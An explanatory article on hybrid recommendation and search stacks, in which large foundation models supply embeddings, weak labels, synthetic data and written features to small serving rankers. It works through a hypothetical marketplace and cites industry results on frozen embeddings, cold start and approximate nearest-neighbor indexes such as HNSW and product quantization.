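# Foundation models as suppliers of embeddings, labels and features to small production models

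## How large models feed small ones, and what an AI service is

A foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the best-known example. Shops, search engines, advertising systems and content filters also use foundation models, though often without a chat interface. In a hybrid stack, a large upstream model turns text and images into numbers, grades examples, or writes descriptions ahead of time. A much smaller serving model then uses these outputs to answer live requests.

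### Ten billion scorings a day

Companies build hybrids mainly because of cost. A hypothetical marketplace with 100 million listings and 20 million searches a day shows why. When a shopper searches for "hand-knitted wool jumper", the system can't examine every listing closely in a fraction of a second, so a fast first step picks 500 candidates. A model called a ranker then scores those 500 so they can be put in order. That makes 500 × 20 million = 10 billion scorings a day, or about 116,000 a second on average.

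Suppose a large model needs 50 milliseconds of one chip's time to process a listing, with or without a query beside it. Using it for all the scoring would take 500 million seconds of chip time a day, or about 5,800 chips running around the clock. Processing each listing once would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 chips for a single day. If sellers then add or edit a million listings a day, processing those would take less than one chip running around the clock. Clever batching would reduce all of these figures, but it is very unlikely to make up for there being 10,000 scorings for every update.

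*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) also says that cross-encoders, language models that take the query and the document together as one input, are often too expensive to run live at scale. It says industrial systems have mostly been limited to training a smaller model from the large one or computing features offline.

Some companies do run a language model live. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built around a language model, whose running cost is roughly proportional to model size times context length (the amount of text the model has to process). Netflix's engineers try to reduce both, and they have the model rank the whole candidate set in a single pass instead of generating an answer piece by piece. In the marketplace, that would mean 20 million long passes a day instead of 10 billion short ones. *MixLM* (2025) describes an intermediate approach, in which one language model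 compresses each item's text into embeddings and a second ranks from a much shorter prompt that contains those embeddings instead of the text. The division of labor between large and small models therefore depends on the price of computing and will change with it. The small serving model can be anything from a formula with a few hundred weights to a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the size of LinkedIn's student model.

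### One listing, one search

A seller posts a grey jumper. An encoder, which is a model that turns an input into an embedding, processes the title and description and outputs a list of, say, 768 numbers. That list is the embedding. Training has arranged the encoder so that similar things get similar lists, and the usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

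cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The jumper's embedding is therefore close to those of other knitwear, even if the seller wrote "pullover" and nobody has clicked on it yet. At four bytes a number, the embedding takes up about 3 kilobytes, and the whole catalog's embeddings take up about 307 gigabytes. The marketplace keeps these in a vector index, a data structure that quickly finds the stored embeddings closest to a query's embedding.

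To catch prohibited goods from embeddings, for example, the marketplace trains a head, a small task-specific part on top of the embedding. The simplest head multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability, so it has 769 parameters to learn. Engineers call the encoder frozen if it stays fixed while the head is trained. The ranker can use the same 768 numbers, usually alongside the price, the seller's rating and the listing's past clicks.

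Heads and rankers need labels to learn from, and click logs supply some. To label whether a listing fits the query at all, the marketplace can pay human judges, or it can use a large model and accept that some of the answers will be wrong. A label from an imperfect source like this is called a weak label. In *MixLM*, a language model with 7 billion parameters grades query–item pairs from real logs on a five-point scale along several dimensions. The engineers then rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1. On an evenly spaced scale from 1 to 5, a 4 would become 0.75.

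Engineers also sort the work by when it happens. Offline work runs in batches, such as a nightly job that encodes the day's new listings. Nearline work follows shortly after an event, as when a shopper clicks on three jumpers and the system updates its estimate of her taste within about a minute. Online work happens while she waits for a response.

A single product can use all three. *From Sessions to Serving* (Hu, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommender behind autodesk.com, a design-software company's website. A pretrained text encoder embeds every page's title and description offline. The system can also learn a separate vector for each item's ID, but the team found this unnecessary and switched it off, so the system can recommend a new page from its text alone. After each burst of user activity, a nearline pipeline recomputes vectors for the current session and the longer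 history, some of them with a language model, and stores them. When a request arrives, a light network merges those vectors with facts such as location and device, and a nearest-neighbor search returns the candidates for a later ranking step.

LinkedIn's *PAIR* (2026), which recommends people to premium members, uses the large model even more sparingly. It computes profile embeddings in an offline batch, and when a member clicks on someone new, it only combines existing vectors, without running the language model again.

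### Four channels

The products of a large model reach a small one by four main routes. In the marketplace they look like this:

| Channel | What the large model produces | What the marketplace stores | What runs while the shopper waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | A vector for each listing | 100 million vectors | A query encoder or a lookup, the nearest-neighbor search, the ranker |
| Labels | Grades for a sample of query–listing pairs | The graded pairs, then the trained ranker | The ranker |
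| Synthetic examples | Invented queries, listings or messages | A larger training set, then the trained model | The small model |
| Written features | Words, categories or numbers, such as "material: wool" | Extra columns in the listings table | A column lookup and the ranker |

The small model uses embeddings and written features for every live answer. A listing that the large model has not processed lacks them, and switching to a new encoder requires a backfill, which means recomputing all 100 million embeddings. Labels and synthetic examples affect only training. If the marketplace switched off its labeling model, the ranker would keep working, at least until the stock and shoppers' tastes drifted from what it had learned.

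Large models that supply labels often act as teachers, producing training targets that a small student model learns to match. *Orchestrating Heterogeneous Experts* (2026) uses large language models to label billions of query–item pairs and puts only the compact student online. Replacing the strongest single teacher with a combination of several models raised the student's AUC (roughly, how often it scores a relevant item above an irrelevant one) from 90.39% to 91.28% on a held-out test set. The gain is modest, and the test did not measure shoppers' behavior, but it shows that improving the teacher can improve a much smaller student.

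A teacher model's labels can supplement the ones a company already has. For Apple's App Store, *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) added millions of model-written relevance labels to a training set that already held click and download logs and a limited number of human judgments. In offline tests, the ranker got better at matching the text of the query and at predicting what users would click or download, even though the added labels concerned only relevance.

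With synthetic examples, the large model supplies training inputs as well as answers. *LLM-I2I* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a language model to improve the dataset from which a small item-to-item recommender learns. The deployed recommender is essentially a table that lists the K most similar items for each item. The system looks up the last M items a user touched and fetches about M × K results, so ten recent items with 50 neighbors each would give the marketplace its 500 candidates, which are then ranked further.

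A language model can write features by reading each item's description and filling in columns for material, condition or style. An ordinary ranker then uses these columns just as it uses the price.

A label can carry less information than an embedding, since a label is often a single number per example and an embedding is hundreds. In *LoopFM*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute a problem in Meta's advertising systems to this limit. As the upstream models grew, a shrinking share of their improvement reached the serving models. In addition to the labels, they give the serving model a sequence of the large model's compressed internal activations for a user's past events (the latest 200 from the last 30 days, for example). They leave out the event in progress, so the large model never has to run while the user waits.

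### Two meanings of "foundation model"

The paper calls Meta's upstream model, which has trillions of parameters, a foundation model, but it is a different kind from Autodesk's text encoder. Autodesk's encoder is a general-purpose model, which learns from general text, images or both and can be used for tasks its developers never considered. Meta's is a company foundation model, which learns mainly from one company's own records, such as who clicked on what. A company model may serve dozens of ad or recommendation products, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as translating a letter.

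Much of the published work on foundation models in recommendation concerns company models. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026), for instance, compares a model with a billion-parameter core against a baseline with 2 million parameters, on a copy of one week of live traffic from a million users. Users never see the results, but downstream systems take in the model's representations and scores as they would in production. New titles are counted as "outside the model vocabulary", which suggests that the model is specific to the company's catalog. The two systems also differ in more than size, so a clear win for the larger one would not isolate the effect of scale.

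Results of this kind say little about what a general-purpose model contributes. Zheng and colleagues break down the information that their serving model gains from the stored embeddings as follows:

gain = temporal + cross-feature − residual

The temporal term is what the user's history adds to the features of the present moment. The cross-feature term comes from signals that only the large model receives, such as activity elsewhere in the company's products. The residual is the information lost in compression. Neither positive term depends on general knowledge of the world. The large model helps because it has access to more of the company's data and compresses it well. A pretrained language model in the marketplace would instead help through its general knowledge. It has no record of any shopper, but it was trained on enough text to give "pullover" and "jumper" similar embeddings.

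In some cases, embeddings reflect both a model's original training and later fine-tuning, as when Hu and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained language model for their own site. Comparing against an unmodified model helps to separate the two effects. *PAIR* compares its retrieval with both LinkedIn's existing member embedding and an off-the-shelf 0.6-billion-parameter encoder.

### What an AI service is

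The idea of an AI service comes from Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) set out to describe advanced AI without assuming a single agent with goals of its own. He describes services as tasks performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) had described AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Rohin Shah, summarizing the report, defines an AI system as a service if it "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong uses the same words and contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

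The marketplace's ranker easily meets this definition. It ranks 500 listings using a fixed set of weights and part of a server's capacity. It has perhaps a tenth of a second to do this, and the task ends when the page loads.

Drexler defines a service by what a system does, regardless of how it is built, so the origin of the ranker's inputs does not affect whether the ranker counts as a service. In his account, a service can also have very broad knowledge while performing a narrow task. His standard example is machine translation, which maps one string of text to another and then stops, but improves as the system learns more about history, chemistry and human motives.

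That makes it hard to say whether a hybrid stack is "narrow." The ranker that puts the grey jumper third has a very narrow task, but it may owe that choice to an encoder that learned from a large part of the public web, and it might have missed the jumper without that encoder. Whether the small model is a narrow service or the last step of a general model's work is partly a conceptual question, and Drexler and Matthew Barnett have argued over how foundation models affect the services picture. It also depends on how much worse the ranking gets without the large model's contribution, which can be measured.

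## Frozen embeddings as input features for rankers and classifiers

Of the four channels, embeddings carry the most detail from the large model into each live prediction. According to *FLUID* (2026), a paper on livestream recommendation, industrial systems commonly attach frozen embeddings to items as extra ranker inputs.

### From a listing to a score

When the seller posts the grey jumper, a background job runs the encoder on the listing. A text encoder first splits the title and description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a vector for each one. A 60-token listing yields 60 vectors, and a longer one yields more. The ranker needs a single vector of fixed length, so the next step, pooling, merges them. Averaging is the simplest way:

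e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Here h₁ to h_T are the token vectors and e is the listing's embedding. Attention pooling instead takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens, so "wool" can count for more than "the". In *PinCLIP*, Beal, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an encoder of this kind at Pinterest, a site where people save images called Pins to themed collections called Boards. The encoder splits a Pin's image into patches, runs the patch and word vectors together through two further layers, and then pools them. The final step scales the result to length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings equals their dot product.

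Engineers can shrink the vector by keeping fewer numbers or by storing each number in fewer bits. Pinterest does both. To store a number x in 8 bits, its engineers turn it into a whole number q:

q = round(x / s), and later x ≈ s · q, with s = 0.5 / 127

A value of 0.0625 is stored as 16, which decodes to about 0.0630. Beal and colleagues found that this rounding had a negligible effect on their offline measures. In *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking*, Su, Bai and colleagues (2025) used only 4 bits for a different set of vectors. This cut the size by 60% compared with 16-bit storage, and AUC on a purchase-prediction model rose by 0.03%. They suspect that coarser rounding makes the model less likely to fit noise.

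The marketplace's 100 million listings would need this much space, leaving out IDs and backup copies:

| Numbers per listing | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 307.2 GB | 76.8 GB | 38.4 GB |
| 256 | 102.4 GB | 25.6 GB | 12.8 GB |
| 64 | 25.6 GB | 6.4 GB | 3.2 GB |

These differences determine where the table can be stored. The serving machines Su and colleagues describe have 24 GB of memory on the GPU and 64 GB off it. The table of 256-number embeddings is too big for either in 32-bit form, but in 4-bit form it would fit on the GPU, with some room left for the ranker.

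The job stores each vector under the listing's ID. For each search, the first step picks 500 candidates and the server looks up their vectors. At 256 bytes each, they total 128 kilobytes per search, or about 30 megabytes a second averaged over the day. The vectors can sit in a separate online store or in a table built into the ranker, and *DashCLIP* (2025) compares the two. Either way, the ranker must get vectors from the same encoder version that produced its training vectors. During a rollout, Su and colleagues attach a version number to the fetched vectors and send them to the ranker with the matching number.

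The server then joins the vector to the listing's other features and computes a score. With a logistic head, the probability of a click is:

p = σ(b + v · x + w · e), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The vector x holds ordinary features such as price, seller rating and past clicks. The vector e is the 256-number embedding, and the large model affects the score only through the term w · e. Training fits b, v and w to the click logs and does not change the encoder. The classifier for prohibited goods can use the same formula, with human decisions about past listings as labels.

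The term w · e is the same for every shopper, so it can only capture that some kinds of listing attract more clicks than others. To match listings to people, the ranker needs another term such as a(u · e), where u is an embedding of the query or of the shopper's recent clicks and a is a learned weight. Most production rankers replace the weighted sum with a neural network that can combine any feature with any other, but the embedding still enters as a block of extra numbers.

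### Training an encoder for work it has not seen

The ranker can't repair the encoder, so the encoder's own training has to put useful distinctions into the vector. Contrastive training does this with pairs. It pulls together the embeddings of things that belong together and pushes the others apart. Beal and colleagues pair each image with its text and use a sigmoid loss, which for image i and text j takes the form:

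L_ij = log(1 + exp(−z_ij (t x_i · y_j + c)))

Here x_i and y_j are the two embeddings, scaled to length 1. The label z_ij is 1 if they come from the same Pin (a true pair) and −1 if they don't (a false pair), and t and c are a scale and an offset. If t is 20 and c is −10, a true pair has a loss of 0.0003 at a cosine of 0.9 and 6.0 at a cosine of 0.2. A false pair with a cosine of 0.9 has a loss of 8.0. Training adds up the losses over all the pairs in a batch and adjusts the encoder to lower the total.

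A batch at Pinterest holds 32,768 images, which makes about 1.07 billion image–text pairs, but the image and text match in only 32,768 of them. The older softmax loss compares each pair with all the others in the batch, so the machines must exchange a lot of data. The sigmoid loss treats each pair separately, which avoids most of that exchange.

About 30% of Pins have no title or description, or have one that is noisy or irrelevant. Pinterest's engineers fill these gaps partly with captions from off-the-shelf image-captioning models and with search queries that led people to save a Pin. The encoder's training set therefore includes some output from general-purpose models.

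Image–text training teaches an encoder what things look like and what people call them, but little about which things people want together, such as a grey jumper and a tartan scarf. Beal and colleagues therefore added a second objective that aligns Pins with each other. They built a graph linking every Pin to the Boards on which users had saved it, took random walks from each Pin, and kept the 50 Pins visited most. Sampling five of those for each starting Pin gave around 2.4 billion pairs, on which they trained with the same kind of sigmoid loss. The full model's retrieval scores were 34% higher on search and 44% higher on related Pins than those of a version with only image–text training. The full model also merged image and text in its extra layers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the second objective.

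A shop without Boards can pair items that the same person clicked on in one session. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *QARM*, do something similar at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform that also sells goods and advertising. They pair each item a user clicked with the most similar of that user's previous 50 clicks, measuring similarity with vectors that an existing recommender had learned from behavior. They then fine-tune the large model on these pairs, making a separate version for each business, because shopping benefits from links between categories of goods, while ordinary video recommendation benefits more from links within a category.

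Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, makes it possible to cut a vector short. An ordinary encoder has no reason to put the important information first, so keeping the first 64 of 256 numbers could throw away almost anything. Beal and colleagues apply the loss to three prefixes of the same vector and add up the results:

L = 0.1 · L(first 64) + 0.1 · L(first 128) + 1.0 · L(all 256)

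Training now also scores the first 64 numbers on their own, with a small weight, while the full vector keeps the largest weight. Engineers then rescale the shortened vector to length 1. Pinterest's team found the 64-number version an acceptable compromise and publishes shortened vectors for teams that can't use all 256 numbers. In the marketplace example, storing 64 numbers per item in 8-bit form would take 6.4 GB.

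### What PinCLIP added at Pinterest

Pinterest trained PinCLIP on about 890 million images, using 64 Nvidia H100 chips and processing roughly 6 billion images, counting repeats. An offline test measured how often a model could take a Pin that a user had looked at and retrieve the Pin the user then saved from among 1.5 million others. PinCLIP ranked the saved Pin in the top ten 57.2% of the time, compared with 23.6% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an off-the-shelf model. The gap mostly shows the value of fitting an encoder to the business, since PinCLIP was trained on Pinterest's own pairs.

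The live tests are cleaner. Pinterest's existing rankers served as the control, and the treatment was the same ranker with PinCLIP as an added feature. The tests ran for more than two weeks and counted Repins, the site's term for saves:

| Surface | All Repins | Repins of Pins under 28 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Home feed | +0.91% | +5.02% |
| Related Pins | +1.84% | +14.15% |
| Search | +0.96% | +15.35% |

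In the advertising ranker, PinCLIP raised the click-through rate by 5.02% and lowered advertisers' cost per click by 0.59%. Clicks on ads less than 14 days old rose by 8.67%. Pinterest also used the embeddings to find candidates by nearest-neighbor search. In a test on related Pins, this raised sitewide saves of fresh Pins by 2.3%.

In search, saves of fresh Pins rose 15.35%, about 16 times the 0.96% rise in all saves. If saves of older Pins had not changed, fresh Pins would account for about 6% of all saves (0.96 / 15.35). A larger share would mean that some saves moved from older Pins to fresh ones. Beal and colleagues don't report the share, so part of the 15% gain may be saves that moved from older Pins.

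### Why items without a history gain most

Most rankers also learn a vector for each item's ID. This ID embedding starts out random, and training changes it only when the item appears in the logs, so it holds nothing useful for a listing posted this morning. *SaviorRec* (2025), about the Chinese shopping site Taobao, reports that counts such as past impressions and clicks are also too sparse for new and rarely seen items. The content embedding doesn't depend on the item's logs or counts. The weights w in the logistic head were trained on clicks on all the other listings, so they apply to the new jumper as soon as its content embedding is computed.

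An old listing has much less to gain. After 40,000 showings and a click rate of 5%, the marketplace knows that rate to within about 0.1 percentage points (one standard error), whatever the photo looks like. Information theory gives the general rule. If Y is whether the shopper clicks, X the features the ranker already has and E the embedding, the most that E can take off the average log loss is:

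I(Y; E | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the click given those inputs, which equals the lowest average log loss any ranker could reach with them. E can remove a lot of uncertainty for a new listing, because X is nearly empty, but less for a well-known listing, because X already covers most of what E could add.

*IDProxy* (2026) also improved AUC more for new posts (0.23% to 0.32%) than for all posts (0.12% to 0.15%) on the Chinese social app Xiaohongshu. Livestreams are the extreme case of cold start, since each broadcast gets a new ID and ends before the model can learn a good ID embedding for it.

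A ranker may still underuse content embeddings. Engineers at Taobao Shangou, a shopping service, built a gate meant to favor ID embeddings for popular shops and content embeddings for obscure ones. According to *GALA* (2026), the gate tended to over-rely on the ID embeddings, which give stronger signals during training. The team had to add a way to keep the training signal flowing through the content side.

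### Embeddings of people

The upstream model can also encode a person's history instead of an item's content. *SAGA* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at PayPal that learns from two years of payments, app use, emails, notifications and account changes. Each event becomes seven tokens, which record details such as the product, the type of action and the kind of merchant. A transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with about 37 million parameters learns to predict the next event. Its vocabulary has only 378 tokens, too few to represent general knowledge. In this report's terms it is a company foundation model, though a small one.

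PayPal froze the model and gave its user embeddings to rankers for marketing messages at different places in the app. In a live test at one of these places, the ranker with embeddings got 5.05% more clicks and 1.53% more conversions than the same ranker without them. At another, clicks changed by −0.06%, which was not statistically significant, and ranking quality had already fallen by 1.4% in offline tests. People rarely engage at this second place, and Pang and colleagues think a general representation of someone's habits can interfere with a signal that is already weak. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it separately.

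Frozen embeddings can make a ranker worse if the model that produces them was trained on too narrow a range of data. In offline tests at the company with the 5.05% gain, embeddings from a model trained only on engagement data made click ranking 0.9% worse. Adding payments data made it 1.7% worse. The embeddings improved click ranking, by 1.7%, only when the model was trained on all the data sources.

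Teads, an advertising company that bids for space on other companies' websites, can't follow one person across devices and browsers. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (Vernier, Barlier et al., 2026) describes an encoder that receives at most a visitor's last 16 events, none older than seven days. If the visitor has opted out of tracking, it receives only the current event. The encoder first learns without click labels, by filling in masked events and matching earlier and later parts of the same person's history. Teads then fine-tunes it on clicks and passes its output to the ranker. Teads can't compute this embedding in advance, so it does so during the auction, and the whole exchange takes less than a millisecond.

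In a seven-day test that split the traffic in half, the click rate rose by 2.13%, with an 80% confidence interval from 1.55% to 3.17%. That is a looser standard than the usual 95%, though the interval is some way from zero. An offline comparison supports the pretraining step. When the team skipped it, the encoder's gain over always predicting the average click rate dropped from 5.47% to 4.67%, below the 5.10% of an earlier, smaller design. Each of these numbers comes from a single training run.

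The team saw no meaningful offline gain when a single linear layer connected the embedding to the ranker. They needed at least two nonlinear layers to get a meaningful gain.

A general-purpose model contributed indirectly to the Teads project. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proposed changes to the encoder's training recipe over 100 rounds, and the engineers kept the ones that helped. Vernier and colleagues note that they did not compare Claude with a simpler search over the same list of possible changes, so most of the improvement may have come from the list itself.

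Item embeddings help most with new items, because an item's content is available from the start. Pinterest's largest gains came on items with no history. User embeddings help more once a user has some history, because the encoder has little input before then. At Teads, the offline gain was 0.99% for visitors with only the current event and 1.62% for those with two or more events.

### A general-purpose language model in a live ranker

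Kuaishou tested a plain off-the-shelf language model, unlike the encoders described so far, in its video-feed advertising (*LEARN*; Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It froze Baichuan2-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it a short text with each product's title, category, brand, price, keywords and attributes. The average of the token vectors from the last layer served as the product's content embedding.

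These vectors then went through a 12-layer transformer that Kuaishou trained on purchases and other interactions, which turned them into user and item embeddings of 64 numbers. A small adapter combined the two and passed them to the ranker along with all its existing features. The test used 20% of the platform's traffic and ran for nine days. Jia and colleagues report a steady and significant rise in revenue and conversions, and they break the revenue gain down by how much history each item or user had:

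| | No or almost no history | Little history | Everyone or everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | +8.77% | +4.63% | +0.35% |
| Users | +1.56% | +5.79% | +0.32% |

New items gained most, as at Pinterest. New users gained much less than users with some history, probably because the system builds a user's embedding from the products they have already interacted with.

In offline tests, Jia and colleagues measured how often an item the user later interacted with appeared among the top 100 suggestions. The rate was 7.51% with the language model's vectors, 5.76% with vectors from BERT, a much smaller and older language model, and 5.03% with learned ID embeddings. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, the gain over BERT is reasonable evidence that a larger general-purpose encoder helps.

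The raw vectors performed very poorly, however. Averaging the vectors of a user's past items and retrieving the nearest products, with no training on Kuaishou's own data, gave a rate of 1.01%, about a fifth of what ID embeddings achieved. The language model's vectors became useful only after a second model was trained on Kuaishou's data to translate them. The live test introduced the vectors and the second model together, so the revenue gains can't be attributed to either one alone.

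More recent systems use language models to reason about users as well as to encode items. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes a system in which a language model infers a person's likely interests from their profile and history shortly before they are needed, and the resulting text is turned into vectors for an advertising ranker. In a seven-day test on 10% of traffic, covering about 40 million users, revenue rose by 1.348%. The gain is more impressive because the baseline was a production ranker with about a billion parameters, but the team had tuned the language model for recommendation beforehand. *Taiji* (2026) describes a similar design that uses an off-the-shelf encoder, Qwen-Embedding-0.6B, to turn the text into vectors.

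Such results depend on which parts of the system were switched on. Hu and colleagues report that Autodesk's live test, for example, compared a learned recommender with hand-written rules and left the language-model features off. Those features have only offline results.

### Why a good embedding can fail

The most common problem is that the encoder was trained for a different purpose from the ranker's, which Luo and colleagues call "representation unmatching". An encoder trained to match images with text will place two nearly identical jumpers close together, but a shopper who has just bought one may want a scarf. At Xiaohongshu, off-the-shelf multimodal embeddings brought limited gains, and adding a small network to map frozen embeddings onto the ranker's ID embeddings brought only marginal gains. *IDProxy* attributes this to the irregular distribution of ID embeddings, which makes a simple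 mapping hard to learn.

A frozen vector also can't improve as the ranker learns. Luo and colleagues therefore replace it with a short code. They sort all the items' vectors into clusters and record the number of each item's nearest cluster center. Then they subtract that center from the vector, cluster what is left over, and repeat. The jumper's code might be 12, 7, 40. The ranker learns its own vector for each code number from clicks, just as it does for item IDs, so these vectors keep changing while the large model stays frozen. A new jumper shares code numbers with older knitwear, so it benefits from what the ranker has already learned about those numbers. In live tests, the whole method, including the fine-tuning on item pairs, raised Kuaishou's advertising revenue by 9.704% and the value of goods sold by 2.296%.

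Su and colleagues measured the effect of freezing embeddings in Pinterest's ad ranker. They pretrained tables of embeddings for ads, users and products on records of who interacted with what, not on content. Freezing the tables while training the ranker changed AUC by −0.01%, and letting training adjust them raised it by 0.09%. These changes are small, but the same tables raised the click-through rate by 2.60% in a live test.

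The tables also went stale. The 0.09% gain held when pretraining used data up to the day before the ranker's training data began. With a three-month gap the gain fell to 0.04%, and with a six-month gap it disappeared. Content embeddings should age more slowly because a photo of a grey jumper doesn't change, though sellers edit their listings and fashions change what shoppers want. User embeddings can go out of date in minutes, so a vector computed once a day misses what the person wants in the current session. *PALATE* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

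The last problem is redundancy. Pinterest's ad ranker already had several pretrained embeddings of Pins, users and products when Su and colleagues added large new embedding tables and trained them from scratch. AUC rose by only 0.01% to 0.02%, which they believe was because the new tables largely repeated what the existing embeddings contained. The formula for I(Y; E | X) predicts this, because each good feature the ranker already has leaves less for the next one to explain. Pretraining the tables with two methods, one on user–Pin interactions and one on a graph of relationships between entities, brought gains of 0.03% and then a further 0.06%.

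A neutral result can also mean that the ranker lacks the data to use an embedding. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) reports that content embeddings alone made no difference in a live test, and became useful only after Netflix pooled training data from several parts of its interface.

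## Finding candidates with embeddings and vector indexes

The marketplace's ranker scores 500 listings per search, and a method that uses much less compute per listing has to pick those 500 out of 100 million. Search and recommendation systems therefore work in stages, and each stage handles fewer items with more compute per item. *PAIR* describes LinkedIn's recommender for premium members, which first filters by location, industry, seniority and language. An embedding search then retrieves about 100 people, and a ranker picks the four who appear on the page. The ranker can only choose among the people it receives, so it can't recover anyone the embedding search misses.

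### Two towers and a dot product

Most embedding searches use a two-tower model. One network, the query tower f, turns the query into a vector. Another, the item tower g, turns each listing into a vector of the same length. The relevance score is their dot product:

s(query, listing) = f(query) · g(listing)

Each tower processes only its own input, so the model can't compare each word of the query with the listing as a cross-encoder can. But this separation lets the marketplace run g on every listing in advance, so a search only has to run f once and compare vectors.

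Training puts both kinds of vector into one space. It works like the contrastive training behind PinCLIP, except that the pairs are queries and the items people chose. For a member who clicked one person and passed over K others, the LinkedIn team's loss is:

L = −log[ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁⁻) + … + exp(s_K⁻)) ], with s = cosine / 0.02

Here s⁺ is the score of the clicked person. With three other people and all four cosines equal, the loss is 1.39. If the clicked person's cosine is 0.05 higher than the rest, the loss falls to 0.22, so small differences in angle change the loss a lot.

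The choice of the K others affects what the model learns. For each click, the LinkedIn team uses three people who were shown in the same session but not clicked, and fills any gaps with random members. An engineer looking for a job tends to click on recruiters and skip other engineers, so this training moves the engineer's vector toward those of recruiters. The team acknowledges the drawback that clicks exist only for people the old system showed.

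### The cost of comparing everything

An exact search of the marketplace would take 100 million × 256 = 25.6 billion multiplications per query, and the marketplace averages about 230 queries a second. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) reports that an exact search through one million vectors of 128 numbers took 94 milliseconds on one processor thread. The marketplace's search needs 200 times as many multiplications, so it would take about 19 seconds if the time grew in proportion. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

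An approximate index searches only a small part of the catalog, so it can miss some of the nearest vectors. Engineers measure this by recall, the share of the true K nearest vectors that the index finds. This differs from the share of relevant items found, because an index with perfect recall still returns irrelevant items if poor embeddings place them closest.

### Walking through a graph

Malkov and Yashunin's index, Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW), links each listing to some of its near neighbors and stacks these graphs in layers. Every listing is in the bottom layer, and a random few also appear higher up. With a setting of M = 16 links, about one in 16 listings in each layer also appears in the next, so an index of 100 million listings has about 6 million in the second layer, 390,000 in the third and only a handful at the top. Links in the sparse upper layers cover long distances.

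A search then runs as follows:

1. It starts at a fixed listing in the top layer, scores that listing's neighbors against the query, and moves to the best one. It repeats this until no neighbor is closer to the query.
2. It drops to the next layer, continues from the same listing, and repeats the process down to the bottom.
3. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best listings found so far, whose length engineers call ef. It takes the closest listing whose links it has not yet followed and scores that listing's neighbors.
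4. It stops when the closest remaining listing is farther from the query than the worst one on the list.

To return 500 candidates, ef must be at least 500. Listings in the bottom layer have up to 32 links each, so following the links of 500 listings takes at most 16,000 dot products. That is about 4 million multiplications, roughly 6,000 times fewer than an exact search needs. The real number varies because the search usually explores some listings that later drop off the list and reaches many neighbors more than once.

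The search misses a listing when it stops in one part of the graph and a better match lies in another. Raising ef lowers this risk but takes more time. The way the index chooses links also lowers the risk. When the marketplace adds the grey jumper, the index considers nearby listings from nearest to farthest and links to one only if it is closer to the jumper than to any neighbor already linked. The links therefore point in different directions instead of all leading to other grey jumpers. Malkov and Yashunin found that without this rule, searches on clustered data got stuck at the edges of clusters and could not reach high recall.

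A marketplace can add new listings without rebuilding the index, since adding one uses the same search. It also needs to update and remove listings as items sell. Removal is harder than adding, and the 2016 paper left both updates and removal for later work.

The links take about 150 bytes per listing at M = 16, or 15 GB in all. The stored vectors also have to be in fast memory, because each step compares the query with some of them. With 8-bit vectors, the whole index takes about 41 GB.

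### Clusters and 32-byte codes

An inverted index groups the catalog into clusters beforehand so that a search can skip most of it. Suppose the marketplace divides its listings into 10,000 clusters of about 10,000 each and stores the center of every cluster. A search compares the query with the 10,000 centers, opens the 50 closest clusters, and scans the roughly 500,000 listings inside, which is 0.5% of the catalog. It misses any good match that lies just across the border in a cluster it did not open. Opening 100 clusters would catch more of these matches but would about double the number of listings scanned.

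Product quantization shrinks the vectors. A listing's 256 numbers take 1,024 bytes at full precision, and the method reduces them to 32 bytes:

1. Subtract the cluster's center from the listing's vector, which leaves a smaller remainder.
2. Cut the remainder into 32 pieces of eight numbers each.
3. For each of the 32 positions, group the pieces from a large sample of listings into 256 clusters and store the centers. This list of centers is the codebook.
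4. Replace each piece with the number of its nearest center. There are 256 possibilities, so this takes one byte.

The catalog's vectors shrink from 102.4 GB to 3.2 GB, and the 32 codebooks add only a quarter of a megabyte. The search doesn't need to rebuild the vectors. It computes the dot product of each piece of the query with each center in that position's codebook, which gives 32 tables T₁ to T₃₂ of 256 numbers. For a listing with cluster center c and code b₁ … b₃₂, the approximate score is:

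s ≈ q · c + T₁[b₁] + T₂[b₂] + … + T₃₂[b₃₂]

The search does the multiplications for the tables once. Each listing then takes 32 lookups and additions, or about 16 million for 500,000 listings.

Rounding lowers recall because listings with the same code in the same cluster get the same score, and listings with similar vectors can swap places. This does limited harm in a first stage, since the ranker reorders the results and only listings near the cutoff could be dropped. Engineers can recover much of the loss by fetching several thousand listings by code and rescoring them with more precise vectors.

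Malkov and Yashunin compared HNSW with product quantization from Faiss, Facebook's search library, on 200 million image vectors:

| Index | Peak memory | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| HNSW, fast build | 64 GB | 42 minutes |
| HNSW, thorough build | 64 GB | 5.6 hours |
| Faiss, 64-byte codes | 30 GB | 12 hours |
| Faiss, 32-byte codes | 23.5 GB | 11 hours |

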